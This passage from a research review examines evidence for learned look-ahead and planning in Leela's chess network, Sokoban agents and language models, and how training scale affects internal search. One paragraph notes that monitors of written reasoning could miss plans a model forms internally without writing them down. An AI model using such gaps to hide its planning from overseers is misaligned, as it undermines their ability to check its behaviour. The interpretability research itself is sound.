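The correct move sometimes ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions "forgotten puzzles". After applying filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move, one that did not capture a piece or give check. Almost half of the winning lines ended in checkmate, many of them on the player's second move.

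The researchers found much the same signs of look-ahead in these positions as in solved puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the future move still supported the correct first move, but not strongly enough. The network gave the correct first move a final probability of only 5.8%, and removing the key L12H12 weight lowered this to 1.0%.

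Some intermediate solutions may still have been lucky. A puzzle counts as forgotten if any earlier layer ranked the correct move first, and the early and middle layers tend to favour captures and checks. Nearly all the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer could rank the right move first because of a general bias towards aggressive moves.

By Sandmann and colleagues' criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that they could use for patching. In 2,068 of these, the penultimate layer still favoured the correct move. Removing the key weight in L12H12 displaced that move in 29.9% of the 2,068. Removing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control. These are minimum figures because information can take other paths. They show that the network often depends on look-ahead to reach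 a solution that it later rejects, but not that it does so in every forgotten puzzle.

The researchers suspected that the late layers had a learned preference for safe play. To measure this, they used handwritten formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, that score features of a position such as king safety or threats. If c is one of these scores, the preference of layer ℓ is

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)],

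where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m, and s′ is the position after that move. This is the average change in the score if the layer's policy chose the move. In 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured attacks on the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against it. They calculated the direction in the activations that would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4% on a general set of 10,000. With the setting that worked best on that set, the network also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used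 to choose the setting. Shifting the activations in random directions worked much less well.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but the recovery rate may overstate how many it explains. The same intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles whose solution had not come first at any layer, where it can't have been restoring an answer from an earlier layer. Puzzle solutions are usually aggressive, so steering a network towards aggression should help anyway. The researchers checked whether the effect came only from favouring captures, checks or sacrifices, and found that steering against threats worked better than favouring those moves would predict.

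Another result supports their explanation more directly. When they steered the network at layer 2, about three quarters of the improvement in recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer. Steering there barely affected how strongly the intermediate layers favoured the correct move, but it weakened the override at the end.

A network can therefore contain an algorithm that influences its output without determining it. Anyone who found look-ahead in Leela and assumed that it controlled the choice of move would predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. An agent's failure to solve a problem also doesn't show that its internal computation missed the solution. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed has a plan for the agent's own steps that doesn't affect the agent's actions while it is pushing a box.

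### What happens when search uses an earlier layer

Leela learns to match the output of a search, so forgetting a puzzle's solution would not be the network's error if the search also favored the safe move. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each puzzle, and the resulting training target gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1%. Training on such positions would therefore have rewarded the solution, but they were probably absent from the training games. A preference for safe moves is useful in most positions, and the network seems to have applied it too broadly.

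The researchers then tested two versions of the full engine, one that guided its search with the policy from the final layer and one that used the policy from the penultimate layer. Both used the full network to evaluate positions. The table shows the share of puzzles in which each version played the correct first move, for different limits on the number of nodes searched.

| Search limit | Forgotten: final layer | Forgotten: penultimate layer | Solved: final layer | Solved: penultimate layer |
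|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 nodes | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 nodes | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 nodes | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 nodes | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

With one node, the engine plays the policy's highest-rated move, so by definition the final layer scores 0% on the puzzles it fails and 100% on the puzzles it solves. Across both sets, the final layer solves about 73% of puzzles and the penultimate layer about 68%. With eight nodes, the penultimate layer does better, solving about 92% compared with about 88% for the final layer. This small amount of search corrects most of the penultimate layer's errors on the solved puzzles, while the final layer's bias toward safer moves still directs the search away from some sacrifices.

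When each played without search, Leela's full network was about 600 rating points stronger than its penultimate layer. Puzzle results can differ from playing strength because puzzles contain far more winning sacrifices than ordinary games do. With enough search, the choice between the two policies hardly matters on these puzzles.

A network that acts without search has no such correction. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the problem could also be harder to correct during training if a model learns only from its own complete attempts. If its preferences make it very unlikely to try the correct move, it will rarely receive the reward that would make that move more likely. The same reasoning applies to a model-free agent learning chess, because it would have no search program to reveal that a sacrifice works.

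### Does Leela's network plan?

The three studies differ in how well they support each of the three requirements for decision-time planning.

| Study | Forms future sequences | Evaluates their consequences | Sequences influence the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Yes, along one line | Partly shown | Yes, in selected puzzles |
| Cruz | Yes, with weak information up to the seventh move and parts of two lines | Not established | Yes, depending on the position |
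| Sandmann and colleagues | Yes, even in many puzzles that the network gets wrong | Incomplete in forgotten puzzles | Yes, but other preferences can override them |

Evaluation is the requirement for which the evidence is least certain. The experiment with piece-movement heads suggests that Leela uses information about what a piece could do after the third move. Leela might be predicting consequences, but blocking the same heads would also disrupt a rule that recognised a familiar mating pattern around the king. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing positions where a familiar pattern is present but an unusual detail several moves later makes the line fail.

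Leela's estimates of its chances also suggest that its evaluation is incomplete. Besides the policy, the network predicts whether the player will win, draw or lose. In forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the player's chance of winning rose from 21.6% before the first move to 75.6% after the correct one. The developers trained these predictions on games played with search, and the search nearly always finds the correct move in these puzzles, so an accurate estimate before the move would have been almost as high as the one after it. The network represented the winning line, but it rated the position as winning only after the correct first move.

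On solved puzzles, the estimate was 63.0% before the first move and 88.6% after it, so the network detected far more of the wins in advance. Leela probably evaluates some future lines by their consequences, but no study has isolated that computation or shown how general it is. The evidence for learned look-ahead is strong, but the evidence for full planning is weaker than it is for the DRC.

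## Does larger-scale training make internal search more or less likely?

Scaling up an agent can mean training it longer, enlarging its network, letting it compute more before each action, or giving it more varied tasks. These changes may have opposite effects on internal search. For example, training longer on the same levels gives an agent more chances to learn shortcuts, while more varied levels make each shortcut less useful. Leela's network is far larger than any DRC and shows signs of look-ahead, but it learned by imitating a search program, so it isn't evidence of what scale does to an agent trained by reward alone.

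The best evidence on scale in model-free agents concerns training length. Planning appears early in training and is still present after 2 billion steps, but it is unclear whether the agent comes to depend on it more or less as training continues.

### How planning develops during training

Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each of the 50 copies of their agent saved during the first 50 million training steps, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. The plan representations largely emerged early in this period. At 50 million steps, the probes scored somewhat lower than on the finished agent, which had trained for 250 million steps, so the representations apparently kept improving slightly.

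The researchers also measured how much each copy could improve its plan during a pause of five thinking steps. They subtracted the macro F1 score at the first tick from the score at the fifteenth. This ability also appeared early, and the copies that improved their plans most during the pause tended to solve the most additional medium levels because of it.

A probe's score can rise during training even if the network isn't learning to plan. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so no probe could predict where it will be in twenty steps. As the agent settles on a policy, its future behaviour becomes easier to predict. The improvement between ticks is better evidence of planning, because the probe's predictions at both ticks are scored against the same later behaviour. However, Bush's group ran its main interventions on the fully trained agent, so they don't show when in training the plans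 began to control its behaviour.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed their agents for 2 billion training steps and measured how many more levels the agents solved with eight thinking steps than with none. Most of this gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. It then plateaued on the hard levels and slowly declined on the medium ones. The agents' scores without thinking steps kept rising.

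| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

### Less search or faster search?

The declining gain on medium levels might seem to show that heuristics gradually replace search. There are several other explanations.

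One possible explanation for the smaller gain from thinking steps late in training is that the agent has fewer failures left to correct. The DRC(3,3) failed 52.1% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 23.4% after 2 billion. At the end of training, six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. If that figure is in percentage points, the extra steps solved about a fifth of the levels the agent would otherwise have failed. Solving the same share at 100 million steps would have added more than ten points. The gain could therefore have halved without any change in how well the agent used the time. This comparison is rough because the levels the agent still fails late in training are probably harder to solve with extra steps.

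The agent might also have learned to take the time it needs. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it develops better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, which makes it less short-sighted by default. A forced pause would then partly duplicate the thinking time the agent already gains by pacing in loops. Counting these loops at successive points in training would test this explanation.

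Search could also have become faster, so that the agent more often finishes its plan before the first important push. Or the agent could have learned to recognise common arrangements of boxes and walls, so it needs less search.

The last explanation is incomplete, because the network whose circuits Taufeeque's group later traced had trained for 2 billion steps and still drew and erased routes, relied on its stored plans, and needed several steps to form them. Search might have become less important than it was at 200 million steps, which one could check by running the same tests on earlier copies of the network.

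The levels with a plugged corridor can be used to measure search speed, because the agent must trace a route back from the far end before it can reject the obvious first push. Bush and colleagues tested their fully trained agent on 80 such levels and recorded, for each corridor length, how many thinking steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
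|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 4 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Going from 4 squares to 14 took two more thinking steps, so the search seems to cover about five squares per environment step. This is between the three and nine squares calculated earlier for a DRC(3,3) drawing a route from one end.

If training makes the agent's search faster, later checkpoints should need fewer thinking steps, but still more for long corridors than for short ones. If the agent instead learns a rule such as "never block a corridor", corridor length should stop affecting how many thinking steps it needs. Bush's agent had not learned such a rule after 250 million training steps, since it failed every level with a 14-square corridor unless it had time to think.

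### Larger networks

Evidence about network size is harder to interpret because most comparisons also change the architecture. Comparisons that use the parameter counts in Guez and colleagues' 2019 paper are also doubtful, because Guez's group told Taufeeque and colleagues that some of those figures were typographical errors. The paper lists 52.6 million parameters for its ResNet and 2.0 million for DRC(3,3), while Taufeeque and colleagues' versions have 3.07 million and 1.29 million.

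The retrained ResNet solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 1 billion steps, the same as the retrained DRC after 100 million. At those points, the ResNet solved 50.0% of medium levels and the DRC 47.9%. When both reached 97.9% on unfiltered levels, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels and the DRC 66.6%. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that ResNets and DRCs with comparable scores on easier levels perform similarly on harder ones.

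If the ResNet used its extra parameters mainly for heuristics that work on easy levels, we would expect it to fall further behind on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues also found future box movements in the ResNet's activations. A probe on all its layers had an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's 86.4%, although the two probes used different levels and different numbers of activations. The larger network therefore seems to represent plans too, although it needed four to ten times as much training to reach the same scores as the DRC.

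A cleaner test would enlarge one architecture and keep the rest of the design fixed. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) did this with simulated robots that had to reach goals. It used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a critic receives a state, an action and a possible goal, and learns to tell whether the agent later reached that goal or the goal came from another episode. An actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The method trains no model to predict the next state, but it differs from the model-free training of a DRC because the agent learns from the states it reached, without an external reward.

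Increasing the depth of both networks from the usual 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by 2 to 5 times on manipulation tasks, by more than 20 times in long mazes, and by more than 50 times on tasks with a humanoid robot. Performance often jumped at a critical depth, which ranged from 8 layers in one maze to 64 in another. A humanoid with 4-layer networks fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16-layer networks walked there. In a maze with a wall in the way, a humanoid with 64-layer networks collapsed, but one with 256-layer networks learned to vault over the wall.

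Increasing depth helped much more than increasing width. Adding four layers of 256 units to a 4-layer network improved performance more than widening its layers from 256 units to 2,048. The wide network has about 35 million parameters, while even a 32-layer network with 256 units per layer has only about 2 million. The gains therefore came mainly from more sequential computation rather than more capacity to store responses.

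We would expect this if some tasks require an internal procedure with a minimum number of steps, but that procedure need not be planning. A robot could vault a wall by reacting well to its current position and speed. Wang and colleagues base their account of these new abilities on performance and observed behaviour, which can't distinguish a planner from a skilled controller.

In separate tests of the actor and critic, deepening the critic helped more in a task where a robot arm pushes an object, while deepening the actor helped more in a large maze. Only the actor runs when the agent chooses an action, so much of the benefit in the arm task probably came from better training signals. If depth produces planning in these agents, the actor from the maze is the best place to look for a planned route.

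Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested for planning in five Qwen-3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. The answer is "accountant", so a model has to write "an" before it, although "a" is more common in English. Only the 14-billion-parameter model consistently wrote "an" in such sentences.

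Hanna and Ameisen then found internal features that represented the planned noun. Setting these to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Planning over longer distances was much rarer. When writing rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom used the planned rhyme to shape the words before it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows why such causal tests matter. In three families of language models, probes detected more information about future text as the models grew. But interventions found places where this information affected the output in only some of the models, depending on their size and architecture. A study that measured only probe scores could therefore report that planning increases with model size even when the models don't use the plans.

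These results show that researchers can test whether a plan causally affects a model's output across a range of model sizes. They don't establish how size affects agents trained by reward, because language models learn mainly by predicting text.

### More computation per decision

Comparing DRC(1,1) with DRC(3,3) gives some idea of the effect of more computation per decision. Taufeeque and colleagues decoded box plans from both during thinking steps, with F1 scores of about 60% for DRC(1,1) and 84% for DRC(3,3). DRC(1,1) was also worse at representing moves far in the future.

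As DRC(3,3) received more thinking steps, it solved levels with longer optimal solutions. DRC(1,1) also solved extra levels, but their optimal solutions did not get longer. More computation per decision may therefore let an agent learn to search further, although DRC(3,3) also has two more memory layers and about 30% more parameters.

Giving a trained agent more time to think has a different effect from training it with more computation. On most collections of unfamiliar and often larger puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues found that two to four thinking steps helped their DRC(3,3) but that more did not. The agent needed 128 thinking steps to solve one large level, but it solved another with up to 16 and failed it with 32. The network had learned to plan within a limited number of ticks, and its memory was not always stable beyond that number.

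### Why scale might favour search

Lee Sharkey's post *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (Conjecture, 2023) argues that ordinary training already provides the conditions for a network to learn its own learning algorithm, which researchers call RL², or meta-reinforcement learning. The agent's weights stay fixed during an episode, but its activations change in a way that lets it adapt to the task.

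Sharkey lists four conditions. The agent's observations must carry information about reward and about its own past actions. It must have a memory, and it must train on a range of tasks so that a fixed sequence of actions won't work. He considers all four common. Even a single maze is a range of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, and an agent without internal memory can sometimes use changes it makes to the environment as a record.

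An agent can adapt without planning, however, so Sharkey needs a further argument to connect RL² with search. He uses a formula for the behaviour that training pushes such an agent towards:

P(a | h) = ∫ P(a | ψ, h) P(ψ | h) dψ.

Here a is the best action, h is the agent's history of observations and actions, and ψ is the hidden facts about its current task. The agent could approximate the formula by imagining a few likely versions of the world, working out the best action in each, and choosing the action that does best overall, which resembles planning. Sharkey calls this and his other arguments weak indications, and acknowledges that the agent could instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole formula at once.

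The later work on DRCs supports his prediction that reward can produce planning, but not this explanation. A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so ψ is known. The integral then reduces to P(a | ψ, h), the best action in a known world. Finding that action is the entire problem in Sokoban, and the formula doesn't specify how the agent should do it.

The four conditions also don't predict where researchers have found plans. A ResNet playing Sokoban seems to represent plans even though it has no internal memory. The ForageWorld agents had memory and varied arenas, but the evidence that they plan is weak. Scaling up RL² might improve adaptation without producing much search.

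Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, give a more direct argument. Suppose training can do a total amount P of optimisation and the task contains N different kinds of situation. Training can spend f(x) of this total on building an internal search procedure that contributes x in every situation. It divides whatever remains among the N situations, as responses suited to each one. The best investment in search is the x that maximises

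(P − f(x))/N + x.

At the maximum, f′(x) = N. If search takes more optimisation to improve as it gets better, greater variety makes it worth building more search. For example, if f(x) = x², the best choice is x = N/2, provided that training has enough optimisation to reach it.

The condition f′(x) = N does not include P, so in this model the best amount of search does not depend on P. Once training has produced that amount, any further training goes into heuristics, which are responses for particular situations. An agent trained longer on the same tasks would therefore rely more on heuristics, and one trained on more varied tasks would rely more on search. This could explain why the gain from thinking time stopped growing after 200 million steps on a fixed set of levels, but that gain is an unreliable measure of search.

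Search and heuristics may also work together, although the model treats them as alternatives. A heuristic for choosing which way to extend a route makes search more effective, because the network wastes fewer ticks on dead ends. Longer training could improve such heuristics and make the network rely more on its search.

### Why scale might favour heuristics

The simplest reason to expect less internal search at larger scale is that a larger network can store more heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) has about 1.4 parameters for each of its 900,000 training levels, and the median solution takes 30 moves, so the network can't have memorised all the solutions. A network a thousand times larger would have about 1,400 parameters per level and might be able to memorise them.

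Whether extra capacity would displace planning depends on how much reward the agent could gain by memorising levels. The DRC solves 99.3% of unseen unfiltered levels, so memorising the training levels could hardly increase its reward. Memorising should help much more when training levels are few or a general method fails on many of them. In the experiment with smaller training sets, DRC(3,3) still generalised better than the slightly smaller DRC(1,1). The evidence from Sokoban so far doesn't suggest that capacity displaces planning, but it covers only networks of roughly 1 to 3 million parameters.

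Long training could favour heuristics through amortisation, which means solving a problem once and reusing the result. If an average episode lasts 30 steps, 2 billion training steps amount to about 67 million episodes, or 74 attempts at each level. Failed episodes last longer, so the true number is lower, but the agent probably sees each level dozens of times. It meets common patterns within levels, such as a box beside a corner, far more often. An agent that recognises these patterns doesn't have to work out their consequences again.

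Agents replace thinking with direct responses when thinking takes time, as Hanna and Corrado's thought MDPs predict. But a DRC's ticks take no environment time, so if its search finds the right push within them, a heuristic that finds the same push earns no more reward. Training favors replacing the search only where a heuristic is more accurate or gives an answer sooner. As its heuristics improve, the agent might therefore stop pausing to think but continue to search during its normal ticks.

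Hubinger and colleagues also expect penalties on computation time to discourage internal optimisation, because using a stored response is faster than searching. A standard DRC has no such penalty, but some agents are penalised for each internal step. Larger-scale training could teach these agents to search only when a decision is difficult, so a fall in their average computation would not necessarily mean they had lost the ability to plan.

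### When an agent can write out its search

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can generate possible solutions, check them and change course in text before they answer. Scaling up this training could therefore increase search in the text without increasing it in the activations. It might reduce the need for internal search, because the model can keep its intermediate results in the text. Hanna and Ameisen point out that systems that monitor a model's reasoning could fail to detect plans it doesn't write down. Measuring only the length or quality of the written reasoning would also miss these plans.

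### The missing experiment

Sokoban is still the best place for a decisive experiment, because researchers already know how to find and change plans there. One could start with a DRC(3,3) that has 32 channels in each memory layer and trains on 900,000 levels, then vary one factor at a time:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Network size | 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels |
| Computation per decision | 1, 3 and 9 ticks |
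| Variety | 9,000, 90,000 and 900,000 levels |
| Training length | Copies saved throughout 2 billion steps |

Another network with 128 channels should train on only 9,000 levels, to test whether capacity matters more when memorising is easier. With this network there are nine designs, so training each from five random starting points would take 45 runs. Comparing copies of the networks saved during training would test the effect of training length without further runs.

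The reward, discount factor, number of layers and mix of level difficulties should stay the same, but the learning rate should be tuned separately for each network size, because a setting that suits a small network may work poorly for a large one. The researchers should also compare copies that solve the same share of unseen levels. Otherwise, they might mistake the effects of greater skill for the effects of network size or level variety.

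Choosing a measure of planning is harder. Gains from extra thinking time depend on how many failures remain, and probes may detect information that the network never uses. Wiping the network's stored plans is a causal test, but a network that searches quickly could rebuild its plan at every move and lose little performance. Its faster planning would then be mistaken for less planning.

A better main test would change a later step in the plan and check whether an earlier action changes to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen set a similar requirement for saying that a language model plans, which is that its representation of a future word must also affect the words that lead up to it. Bush and colleagues tried a version of this test in 200 corridor levels, none of which their agent could solve without thinking steps. They edited the agent's memory to indicate that it would later step into the corridor.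 Editing the second memory layer this way very often led the agent to push the near box out of the way and solve the level, even though the edit did not specify that push.

If a copy can already solve these levels, the researchers could instead erase the later step and check whether that copy now blocks the corridor. Each copy would need its own probes, and random vectors of the same size would serve as a control.

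This test would establish that later steps influence earlier ones, but not that the network evaluates its routes. The researchers should therefore also repeat the test from the circuit analysis in which they reversed the negative signal at a wall, causing the network to keep a route that it would normally erase. Finally, they should decode the plan at every tick to measure how quickly it forms. Together, these measurements could distinguish the main possibilities:

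| Effect of scale | Time for the plan to form | Effect of editing a later step | Effect of reversing the signal at a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| More search | Same or longer | Stronger | Stronger |
| Faster search | Shorter | About the same | About the same |
| Heuristics replace search | Little change from tick to tick | Weaker | Weaker |

The most informative comparison would be between the 128-channel networks trained on 9,000 and 900,000 levels. If spare capacity encourages heuristics mainly when tasks repeat, both edits should have less effect in the network trained on 9,000 levels than in the one trained on 900,000. If the edits have equally weak effects in both of these networks but strong effects in the 32-channel one, size itself would be the more likely cause.
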